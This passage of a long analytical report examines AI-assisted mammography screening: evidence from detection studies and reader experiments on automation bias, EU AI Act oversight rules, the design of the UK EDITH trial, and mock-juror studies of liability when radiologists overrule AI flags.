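Each woman in the Hungarian and Scottish studies had an ordinary reading first, so counting the cancers that the reviews added did not require a control group. ASSURE needed one and used earlier patients. Louis and colleagues adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, breast density and the radiologist. The adjusted increase in detection was 1.3 per 1,000, but the confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 2.2.

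The results were not adjusted for the time since a woman's last mammogram, which was a serious problem in Copenhagen. The two periods also covered different months of the year. If more women with overdue mammograms attended in the autumn of 2022, detection would have risen even without AI.

One of the study's checks leaves some doubt about whether the safeguard review caused the rise in detected cancers. Louis and colleagues ran the AI on the cancers from both periods and found that the mix of suspicion levels had not changed. If the review had caused the rise, almost all the extra cancers should have had high scores, which should have increased the share of high-scoring cancers. A general rise in cancer among the women attending would have left the mix unchanged. However, the share could not have grown much if nearly all the cancers already had high scores.

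ASSURE has no data on interval cancers or the stage of the cancers found. American women usually have a mammogram every year, so the next screening round could reveal the first wrongly dismissed flags much sooner than in Europe. The women reviewed in late 2022 were due for another mammogram in late 2023.

### One company behind all the software

Ng led the Hungarian study while working for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which made Mia. Her colleagues on the study included staff of MaMMa Klinika. Kheiron is now part of DeepHealth, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026). DeepHealth therefore owns the software used in Hungary, Aberdeen and ASSURE, and Ng is an author of all three papers.

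The Aberdeen evaluation has the strongest safeguards against bias. The NHS AI in Health and Care Award paid for it, and university and health service researchers analysed the data in a secure workspace that the company could not access. ASSURE had no outside funding. Seven of its nine authors were DeepHealth employees or shareholders, and the other two consulted for the company. *Study Shows Effectiveness of Novel AI-Powered Breast Cancer Detection Workflow* (Imaging Technology News, 2025) reports that DeepHealth belongs to RadNet, which has built its own breast screening programme around this workflow. Louis and colleagues treat the data and code as the company's intellectual property and have not released them, so outside researchers cannot work out how often a safeguard review changed a radiologist's mind.

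## Reader experiments: who is misled by wrong AI advice

In live screening, researchers rarely know what a radiologist would have decided without the AI, or whether a dismissed flag marked a cancer. Live programmes also yield few AI errors to study. In the German study, radiologists using the AI found only 20 cancers that it had tagged as normal, too few to show which radiologists are good at catching its mistakes.

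Experiments avoid these problems. Researchers pick old mammograms from women whose later health they know, show the same images to the same readers with and without AI, and include as many AI errors as they like. The AI can either mark harmless tissue (a false prompt), which may cause a false alarm, or fail to mark a cancer (false silence), which may lead the reader to miss it.

### Twelve planted errors

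In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The researchers had simulated the AI, so they could choose when it would be wrong. It was right on the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

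| Radiologists | Number | Correct grade when the AI was right | Correct grade when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows how often radiologists correctly overrode the AI. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), overrode five or six of the AI's 12 errors. The inexperienced ones overrode two or three.

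The fall from about 80% overstates the harm done by wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers had no readings without AI for comparison, so the gap also includes any help from correct suggestions. The strict scoring also counted a radiologist as wrong for choosing grade 5 instead of grade 4, although both grades normally lead to a biopsy.

When the suggested grade was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it much further than very experienced ones, with a mean bias score of 4.0 against 1.2. When it was too low, radiologists at every level were equally easy to mislead, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026). The experiment had only five very experienced readers, so it could easily have missed a difference.

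A brain-scan experiment supports the finding about false prompts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, and the AI sometimes marked one that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI's marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without them.

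### False silence misled experienced readers too

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten readers from the NHS screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with software from Lunit, the company whose product Stockholm used. Cameras tracked their eye movements. The researchers used the software's real errors, choosing many examinations it had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women.

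For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). For the 14 healthy women with false prompts, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, which means a typical reader wrongly recalled about 11 of them without AI and eight or nine with it.

The researchers suggest that software makers should concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since human readers may dismiss false prompts. They add that makers should not do this by putting more marks on the image, because readers took a median of 34 seconds over examinations with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none.

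The readers may not be as good at dismissing false prompts as this suggests, because some of the prompts were weak. The software displayed every area that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman whose highest mark scored 35. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, and only two did so with it. In Stockholm, where the threshold was 53.4, a score of 35 would have counted as negative. A low-scoring mark can evidently reassure a reader, so the experiment is weak evidence about confident false prompts like those that misled radiologists in the Dratsch experiment.

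Both of Taib and colleagues' main results also mean that readers recalled fewer women in the second round. Every reader did the round without AI first, so if they had become more cautious about recalling women over the six weeks, the figures would have moved in the same directions. A comparison group that read twice without AI could have ruled this out.

Eye tracking partly explains the missed cancers. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that "the visual search itself contracted". But the pause rate fell by only 6%, while readers found 45% fewer of these cancers. Some readers probably looked at a tumour and decided against a recall because the AI had marked nothing there.

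In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), correct AI suggestions did not change how the readers searched. Ordinary AI output did in an earlier experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), where radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and ranked them by suspicion slightly more accurately with AI, but their sensitivity and specificity did not change (Hall, 2025, *Mammography Study*). Looking less at the rest of the breast saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but risks missing a tumour elsewhere.

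### The case mix moved readers more than the AI did

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports how three Swedish breast radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Nobody told them how common cancer was in the set. They first read all the mammograms without AI and held consensus discussions as in real screening, then repeated the exercise six weeks later with Lunit's software.

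| Who judged the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

When radiologists moved from ordinary screening to the experiment, their sensitivity rose by 20 percentage points and their specificity fell by 31. The researchers think the radiologists gradually realised how many cancers there were and began to recall on weaker evidence. Using the AI then lowered sensitivity by 6 points and raised specificity by 19.

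The case mix may not explain all of the larger shift. The study used different radiologists from the original ones, and they had no earlier mammograms or medical histories. The lack of earlier images alone would produce more false alarms.

The AI's effect is easier to isolate here, since the same radiologists read the same images with and without AI. With AI, their sensitivity moved about half of the way towards the AI's, and their specificity moved two thirds of the way. The researchers distinguish this shift towards the AI's operating point from a general increase in mistakes caused by over-reliance. Such a shift can be useful, and the MASAI trial in Malmö deliberately encouraged one. In the reader experiment, it spared 71 healthy women a false alarm, but the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23.

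Counting first and second readings together, the radiologists dropped a suspicion 168 times when they had the AI's output and added one only six times. They were right to drop it in 111 cases, or two thirds. The second reader dropped 41% of suspicions and the first readers 21%, and both were right about a similar share of those they dropped. The paper gives conflicting accounts of who was more experienced, so the difference is not evidence about the effect of experience.

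### Calcifications, masses and small tumours

The Swedish counts also show when the radiologists were right to defer to the AI. An examination with several signs can appear in more than one row of the table.

| What the radiologist had seen | Suspicions dropped | Woman had no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry between the breasts | 34 | 30 (88%) |
| Distorted tissue | 46 | 36 (78%) |
| Mass | 73 | 44 (60%) |
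| Calcifications | 17 | 5 (29%) |

The radiologists rarely dropped a suspicion about calcifications, and when they did, they were usually wrong. The numbers are small, but a reader who suspects cancer because of calcifications should probably be slow to defer to an AI that has flagged nothing.

A French experiment tested the opposite decision, rejecting a false AI mark. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists in Strasbourg act as second readers after either an AI or a human colleague. The radiologists rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large calcifications, 46% on tiny ones and only 21% on harmless masses. Readers in London had complained that their AI flagged too many calcifications. Judging by the Strasbourg figures, people are relatively good at correcting this error.

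Recalls that human readers add to the AI's are most useful for the kinds of cancer that AI tends to miss. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers that the AI missed and a human caught with 11 that a human missed and the AI caught. The AI's misses had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the human misses. Fourteen radiologists who examined all 26 cancers also tended to find the AI's misses less suspicious, though they often disagreed.

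To correct a wrong all-clear from the AI, a reader therefore has to search carefully for small, faint tumours, and the all-clear seems to discourage that kind of search. Correcting a human miss may be easier, because the AI can mark a larger tumour that looks suspicious once someone notices it.

### Specialists and general radiologists in South Korea

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) compared decisions made with and without AI in the real screening of 24,543 women at six South Korean hospitals, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. A breast specialist with more than ten years' experience first recorded a decision without AI, which the software locked. The specialist then saw the AI's marks and score and recorded a second decision, which determined whether the woman was recalled.

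General radiologists, who do most of the country's screening, read the same mammograms in the same two steps. Their readings were a simulation and did not affect any woman's care.

| | Recalls | Cancers found | False alarms | PPV of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists without AI | 1,100 | 123 | 977 | 11.2% |
| Specialists with AI | 1,113 | 140 | 973 | 12.6% |
| General radiologists without AI | 1,548 | 95 | 1,453 | 6.1% |
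| General radiologists with AI | 1,690 | 120 | 1,570 | 7.1% |
| AI alone | 1,535 | 128 | 1,407 | 8.3% |

With AI's help, the general radiologists found 25 more cancers but also raised 117 more false alarms. The specialists found 17 more cancers and raised four fewer false alarms. They accepted some of the AI's flags but rejected at least 422.

Specialists using AI had far fewer false alarms than the AI alone and found at least 12 cancers that it had not flagged. General radiologists using AI recalled more women than the AI alone and found eight fewer cancers. The difference of eight cancers could easily be due to chance, but the difference in recalls is too large to be chance. On these figures, a programme would benefit from letting specialists overrule the AI, but not from letting general radiologists do so.

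However, the study's design favours the specialists. Only women whom a specialist recalled after seeing the AI's output went for assessment. A cancer that only a general radiologist spotted would usually have gone unconfirmed. Cancers that the AI flagged were more likely to be confirmed, because the specialists saw its flags before making their final decision.

For the same reason, the study could hardly detect specialists who were misled when the AI failed to mark a cancer. If a specialist suspected a cancer but dismissed it because the AI had marked nothing, the woman would not have been recalled, and the cancer would usually have stayed hidden. Chang and colleagues plan to publish data on interval cancers after 2026, using the national cancer register, which should reveal some of these cases.

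### Specialisation is not the same as years in practice

American screening shows the same contrast between specialists and general radiologists. In the ASSURE reanalysis, AI raised detection only among the general radiologists. Hall reports that they had more experience than the specialists, with a median of 19 years against 11. Regular work on breast images may therefore matter more than total years as a radiologist, although the general radiologists also had more room to improve because they missed more cancers without AI.

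Wrong AI advice misled early-stage trainees much more than advanced ones in an experiment at Ankara University. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step in 45% of cases when the estimate was badly wrong and 77% when it was right. Advanced trainees, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, chose correctly in 89% of cases when the estimate was badly wrong and 91% when it was right.

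The advanced trainees in Ankara resisted the AI's wrong advice even when it rated a cancer as low risk. They gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, while the early-stage trainees gave them 3. Unlike the experienced readers who were misled when AI failed to flag a cancer, the Ankara trainees did not have to find anything. The text described the suspicious lump, and they only had to notice that the AI's estimate did not fit it. Training seems to help readers resist wrong advice more when they are judging a visible finding than when they are searching for one.

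### Knowing that the opinion came from an AI

The Strasbourg experiment is one of the few to have randomised both whether a human or an AI read first and whether the second reader knew which it was. The four second readers each judged mammograms from 220 women, for 1,760 readings in all. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of overturning it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They corrected the AI in 19.1% of readings when they knew it was an AI and in 13.6% when they did not.

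These readers were more critical of the AI, and on the whole the criticism was justified. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match human sensitivity, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms than human first readers did. The readers' corrections did not make up for the difference. Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time after an AI first reading and 85.0% after a human one. The readers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers, while the paper's overall counts imply that they dismissed no correct human marks on cancers.

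*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a conflicting result from an experiment by Gaube and colleagues. Humans wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy equally under either label. The Strasbourg result fits better with the Stockholm panel's reluctance to accept flags from the AI alone, but four readers at one hospital are too few to settle whether the label matters.

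### Judging before seeing the AI's output

Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before seeing the AI's, and calls this the easiest protection available. In the experiments that follow this order, wrong advice seems to do less damage.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's output and could change their answer. Wrong output lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct output raised it by about 13 points, both overall and among students. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. They switched to the AI's side of a clinical cut-off in 67 of 560 assessments, correctly in 29 and wrongly in 38. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

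Trainees in Craiova, Romania, who had already recorded their own grades also changed few of them after seeing the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten trainees grade 223 breasts, then showed them their own grades and the AI's output four weeks later. The trainees changed 9.7% of the grades, and their sensitivity for suspicious findings, measured against an expert panel, rose from 72% to 82%.

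These figures are not directly comparable with the fall from 80% to 20% in the Dratsch experiment, because the tasks differ and the 7% of wrong switches in the pathology experiment is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Making an assessment before seeing the AI's may also make a reader cling to a mistake, which might be one reason German radiologists rejected half of the alerts they saw. A fair test would use the same images and randomise whether readers see the AI output before or after making their own assessment. Jessie Gommers, who worked on the 2025 eye-tracking experiment, told AuntMinnie that her team is comparing AI output that appears immediately with output that appears only on request.

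### Does the laboratory exaggerate the problem?

Experiments differ from screening in ways that could inflate automation bias. The AI was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms in the Dratsch experiment and 47% in the Nottingham one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the Dratsch figures directly to practice because the AI was wrong so often and was simulated. Readers also know that carelessness in an experiment won't harm a patient. Thomas Dratsch told RSNA that feeling accountable for a decision can reduce the bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size of the bias appears to vary with accountability.

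The Swedish experiment supports the objection. Of the 168 suspicions that the radiologists dropped, 161 had a grade of 3 out of 5, a low grade given that most of their suspicions were graded 3 or higher. Without AI, these radiologists had recalled a third of the healthy women, so they would probably never have raised many of these suspicions in ordinary screening. Part of the AI's effect was therefore to reduce excess suspicion that the experiment had caused.

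A high error rate could also make an experiment understate the bias, because readers who often catch the AI making mistakes have reason to distrust it. In live screening, an all-clear is almost always right, so trust can grow for years. Paola Clauser, a Vienna radiologist who wrote an editorial on the Nottingham study, warns in Hall's report that experienced readers used to a good AI might not notice if it got worse after a software update.

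In screening practice, panels in Stockholm and London dismissed most of the AI's flags, so experienced clinicians working in groups are not easily misled by false ones. But wrongly tagging an examination "normal" may cause real harm, because clinicians in the German study appeared to find fewer cancers than expected among examinations with that tag.

Before modern AI, American clinics widely used computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Its record also gives reason to take the laboratory warnings seriously. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites an experiment in which the software's wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided, and a population-scale comparison in which overall accuracy was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pesapane adds that studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show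 the expected benefit.

Even if the Nottingham result held fully in practice, the total harm would depend on how many cancers the AI misses. In the Korean study, the AI failed to flag 20 of the 148 known cancers. If readers' sensitivity on those 20 fell by 32 percentage points, they would miss six or seven more cancers, or about one for every 3,800 women screened. The specialists found 17 more cancers with the AI, so the balance would still be favourable. It would be less favourable with an AI that missed more cancers, or for readers who had less to gain from its flags.

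Researchers could measure the bias under realistic conditions by adding a few old mammograms with known AI errors to ordinary worklists. Radiologists would not know which ones they were, cancer would remain rare, and every decision would feel important. If sensitivity on the cancers in those mammograms still fell by close to 32 points when the AI's output was visible, the laboratory setting could not explain the drop.

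## Guidelines, law and liability: who must have the last word

In South Korea, overruling the AI helped when specialists did it but not when general radiologists did. Screening rules rarely distinguish between the two groups. They mostly set how many people must read a mammogram, without specifying which reader's judgement should prevail when the AI disagrees.

### How many people must read each mammogram

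Standard practice in the NHS is still for two people to read each mammogram. According to Zhang's (2026) Xinhua news report, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, the NHS will change this only if evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective. The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer, which writes the EU's screening guidelines, likewise suggests double rather than single reading, with consensus or arbitration when the readers disagree.

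Sweden and Denmark have gone further in practice. The Stockholm hospital used to have two radiologists read each mammogram, in line with Swedish national guidelines, but now uses AI in place of one of them. Copenhagen does the same for mammograms that the AI clears. In both programmes, radiologists still make every recall decision.

National guidelines also determine whether a programme can use certified software such as Vara's, which clears mammograms without a radiologist. A country that requires two human readers can still use AI to mark images or as an extra reader, but not to reduce the number of human readings, which is the main attraction for programmes short of staff.

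### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. The design must also help overseers understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

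The rule applies to mammography software through the EU's medical device law. AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. Software that informs a diagnosis normally needs such an assessment.

The obligation does not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in products such as medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Britain is outside the EU, so the Act does not govern the NHS's own use of AI.

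Article 14 requires that people be able to override the software, but not that a person look at every mammogram. The Act requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for medical images. Software that clears mammograms on its own might therefore comply if staff can monitor it, inspect individual results and switch it off. It is uncertain how regulators will interpret the article in such a case.

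The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may also do little to prevent the error that most worries screening researchers, which is missing a cancer that the AI has not marked. In the Nottingham experiment, experienced readers found fewer of these cancers. Knowing about automation bias may lead a reader to reconsider a mark on the image, but she has no such prompt when the AI leaves a tumour unmarked.

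### EDITH: which human keeps which decision

The EDITH trial will test two AI arrangements against ordinary double reading. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. News reports of "nearly 700,000" are based on this figure. Cambridgeshire was the first area to start, in November 2026. The registration names 21 centres, all in England, but the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says centres in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will also take part.

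The researchers randomise clinic days, so all women who attend a centre on the same day are in the same group. They also assign one AI product to each centre at random. Each group should have about 220,000 women. Women can opt out of having AI analyse their mammograms, but those who stay in will not know which group they are in.

| Group | Who reads the mammogram | Who can dismiss the AI's suspicion | Who can recall despite a low AI score |
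|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary double reading | Two humans | No AI | No AI |
| AI as second reader | One human, then the AI | Arbitrators | The reader asks for a recall and arbitrators agree |
| AI triage, low score | One human who knows the score | No suspicion to dismiss | The reader asks for a recall and arbitrators agree |
| AI triage, high score | Two humans who know the score | Both readers together, or arbitrators if they disagree | Does not apply |
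| AI triage, very high score | Two humans who know the score | Arbitrators, in every case | Does not apply |

The arbitrator is either a single third expert or a panel. According to the registration, all groups will have "final decisions about cancer detection made by at least two human experts". This can't be true of every woman, because if neither the first reader nor the AI flags her mammogram, she gets a normal result after only one person has looked at it. The statement makes sense for contested cases, which both the first reader and an arbitrator assess.

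In Malmö, recall was the default for women with the highest AI scores. EDITH sends all such women to arbitration, with no stated presumption in favour of recall. The two readers therefore cannot clear these women by themselves, but the arbitrators can.

Each centre also has a short run-in period, in which two experts read as usual and may consider the AI's result too. This gives readers some practice with AI before the comparison starts. Almost none of the London arbitrators had such practice.

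### What EDITH will count as success

The two main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers regard one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain, about 11% on top of England's current rate of 9.0. They will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000, a limit they set after consulting patient representatives and other researchers.

It is hard to meet both of these targets just by adding recalls. In Aberdeen, recalls prompted by AI flags had a PPV of 20%, so finding one more cancer took five more recalls. An AI group in EDITH with the same yield would have to avoid about three ordinary recalls per 1,000 women to stay within the limit. That is possible, since total recalls fell in both Stockholm and London when the AI replaced a reader. But a centre that monitors its recall rate will have a reason unrelated to the images to dismiss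 AI flags.

Arbitrators could decide the result of the second-reader comparison. Kelly and colleagues calculated that the AI would add 1.5 cancers per 1,000 before arbitration, well above EDITH's target. If arbitration reduced the gain to 2.6%, as it did in the London study, only about 0.2 per 1,000 would remain. The detection rate alone would not show whether the AI had found few extra cancers or arbitrators had dismissed the ones it found.

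### Will anyone follow the dismissed flags?

The researchers will collect the information needed to judge the dismissed flags, but the registration lists no outcome specifically for them. The researchers plan to follow women for four years after screening, through the screening programme and cancer registries. The secondary outcomes cover all women in each group and include the arbitration rate, interval cancers within three years and cancers found at the next screen.

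Another secondary outcome is "reader behaviour and performance". The registration's list of things to measure includes the AI product, its threshold, the reader's experience, the time spent reading and the length of a reading session. An analysis of dismissals could fit under this heading. It would link each AI flag to the arbitrators' decision and any later cancer, and check whether the cancer was at the spot the AI had marked.

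Even then, the answer would come late, because the main analysis will take place at the end of the four-year trial, before the interval cancers are known. According to the registration, recruitment was planned to run from May 2026 to November 2028, but it began about six months late, and CNA reports that the trial will last three years. The NHS could therefore have to decide whether to adopt AI when it knows how many cancers each arrangement found but not how many the arbitrators wrongly dismissed.

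The universities of Cambridge and Warwick will consider requests for the data and the mammograms at the end of the trial, so outside researchers may be able to analyse them. The trial's researchers also plan to run the competing AI products on the same stored mammograms, which could show whether several products flag the same finding that arbitrators dismissed.

### The radiologists' response

The UK's Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to cut delays for patients. The warning is fair given the trial's timetable. Two thirds of the women will be in an AI group, so participating centres may save some readings, but other centres must wait for the results.

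In the *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*, Katharine Halliday, then president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said that "expert clinical oversight will be essential" as the NHS adopts AI. The College has a professional interest in keeping radiologists in charge, but the evidence from Malmö and South Korea is compatible with its view, at least where the radiologists are experienced.

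In its position paper *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare*, the Royal College of Radiologists also proposes a national deliberation on medical liability involving AI and a national system for monitoring AI after hospitals start using it.

### Mock jurors and the missed finding

Radiologists have reason to care about blame. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of respondents from the Society of Breast Imaging, an American professional group, named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and the woman later develops cancer, her lawyer may be able to show that flag to the court.

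Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how lay people would judge such a radiologist. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Some jurors read that no AI was involved, some that the AI had also missed the finding, and some that the AI had found it. Others were also told how often the AI was wrong.

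The table gives the share of jurors who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

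Radiologists who missed a finding that the AI had correctly flagged were more likely to be judged liable than those who missed it without AI, by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed the finding, the likelihood was about the same as with no AI. Telling the people judging the case that half of the AI's flags were wrong removed the increase for the brain bleed. In the cancer case, which is closer to screening, the same information lowered the likelihood by only six points, which could easily be chance.

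Screening software's flags are wrong far more often than those of the AI in this experiment. In Stockholm, about 92% of the AI's flags had no confirmed cancer, rising to 99% for flags raised by the AI alone. A defence lawyer could give a jury these figures, and they might help the defence more than the 50% figure did, but the experiment did not test rates that high.

The same group later tested whether the order of work affects how jurors judge a radiologist. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors, in two groups, considered the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan. Nearly 75% found against the radiologist who had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had reviewed it twice. The German alert prompts a similar second look, because it appears after a first reading. A radiologist who rejects the alert might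 therefore be easier to defend than one who saw the AI's mark from the start. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second review also reduces blame when the AI has missed the finding.

### Judgement by doctors instead of jurors

Most screening programmes that use AI are in countries where juries do not decide malpractice cases. In England a judge decides negligence claims, and German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore put a malpractice case to 248 German physicians as well as to 1,202 American and 1,358 German lay people.

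The case concerned a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. The physicians' average rating was 6.03 for accepting and 5.31 for rejecting, a gap about as large as the one among American lay people (5.45 and 4.74). When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting were about equally acceptable. Physicians, like jurors, therefore judge it less reasonable to contradict an AI that recommends the standard dose, although the physicians gave higher ratings overall.

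The result is hard to apply to mammography. A clinician who rejects a standard dose recommended by AI departs from both the AI and normal medical practice. A panel that dismisses an AI flag departs only from the AI, because panels routinely dismissed more than half of the flags raised by a single reader long before AI. An expert witness who knew this might see a dismissed flag as ordinary care.

### How patients react

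Patients also seem to judge the two kinds of override differently. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a lung scan. The radiologist either worked alone, agreed with the AI, advised more testing than the AI, or advised less testing.

| Radiologist's position | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) | Would follow the radiologist's advice |
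|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.57 | 7.45 | 63.0% |
| Agreed with the AI | 4.55 | 7.55 | 63.3% |
| Advised more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64.5% |
| Advised less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 6.82 | 47.9% |

Radiologists lost support only when they advised less testing than the AI. The advice in the last row was the same as in the first two, to repeat the scan in six months, so participants marked it down only because the AI had recommended more. In screening, this is equivalent to penalising a radiologist for dismissing an AI flag but not for recalling someone the AI had not flagged.

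The reaction varied with people's attitudes to medicine. About 40% of participants generally preferred to do everything possible, and were especially critical of radiologists who advised less testing than the AI. The 19% who preferred to do only what was necessary were more critical than others of radiologists who advised extra tests, but no more supportive of those who advised fewer.

### From blame to overrides

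Taken at face value, these experiments give a reader reasons to accept AI flags and few reasons to hesitate before an added recall. A reader who dismisses a correct flag may face a harsher jury and a less trusting patient, whereas recalling a healthy woman whom the AI had cleared leaves no missed cancer to sue over. The likely effect would be more recalls and more false alarms.

Mock jurors were most lenient towards a reader who missed a finding when the AI had missed it too and the jurors knew that its all-clears were rarely wrong. A reader with a faint suspicion might therefore feel safer dismissing it after an AI all-clear. This would discourage added recalls and reinforce the automation bias that makes readers search less carefully.

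All of this is inference from invented cases, none of which involved a mammogram. In the malpractice experiments, participants knew that the patient had come to harm, which a radiologist reading a scan cannot know. No one measured whether reading about the verdicts changed radiologists' decisions. Women in screening seldom learn that a reader and the AI disagreed. Those in EDITH will not know whether AI analysed their images, so they are unlikely to lose trust in a reader for overruling it.

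Override rates provide little evidence that fear of blame makes readers accept the AI's flags. In the American community practice, where a missed cancer could lead to a jury trial, reviewers dismissed 94% of flags, almost the same share as in Aberdeen and Hungary. The American software used a different threshold and the reviewers had a different role, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate effect. A hospital could test for this effect more directly by checking whether its readers dismiss fewer flags once the AI's marks are kept in the permanent record.

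## Designing the human veto as the AI gets stronger

Recalling a healthy woman does harm, C, through worry, extra X-rays and perhaps a biopsy. Recalling a woman with cancer brings a benefit, B, because her treatment starts earlier. If p is the probability that a woman has cancer, given the opinions of both the AI and the human, recalling her does more good than harm when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. A programme should therefore recall her when p exceeds the threshold t = C/(B + C). If the programme thinks finding one cancer early is worth 19 needless recalls, t is 1/(19 + 1), or 5%.

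A human veto helps only when the reader's opinion moves the probability of cancer across the threshold for recall. If that threshold is 5%, for example, and the probability stays above 5% even after a reader has called the mammogram normal, letting the reader dismiss the AI's flag does harm on average. The right threshold depends on how people weigh missed cancers against false alarms.

### How a better AI reverses the right decision

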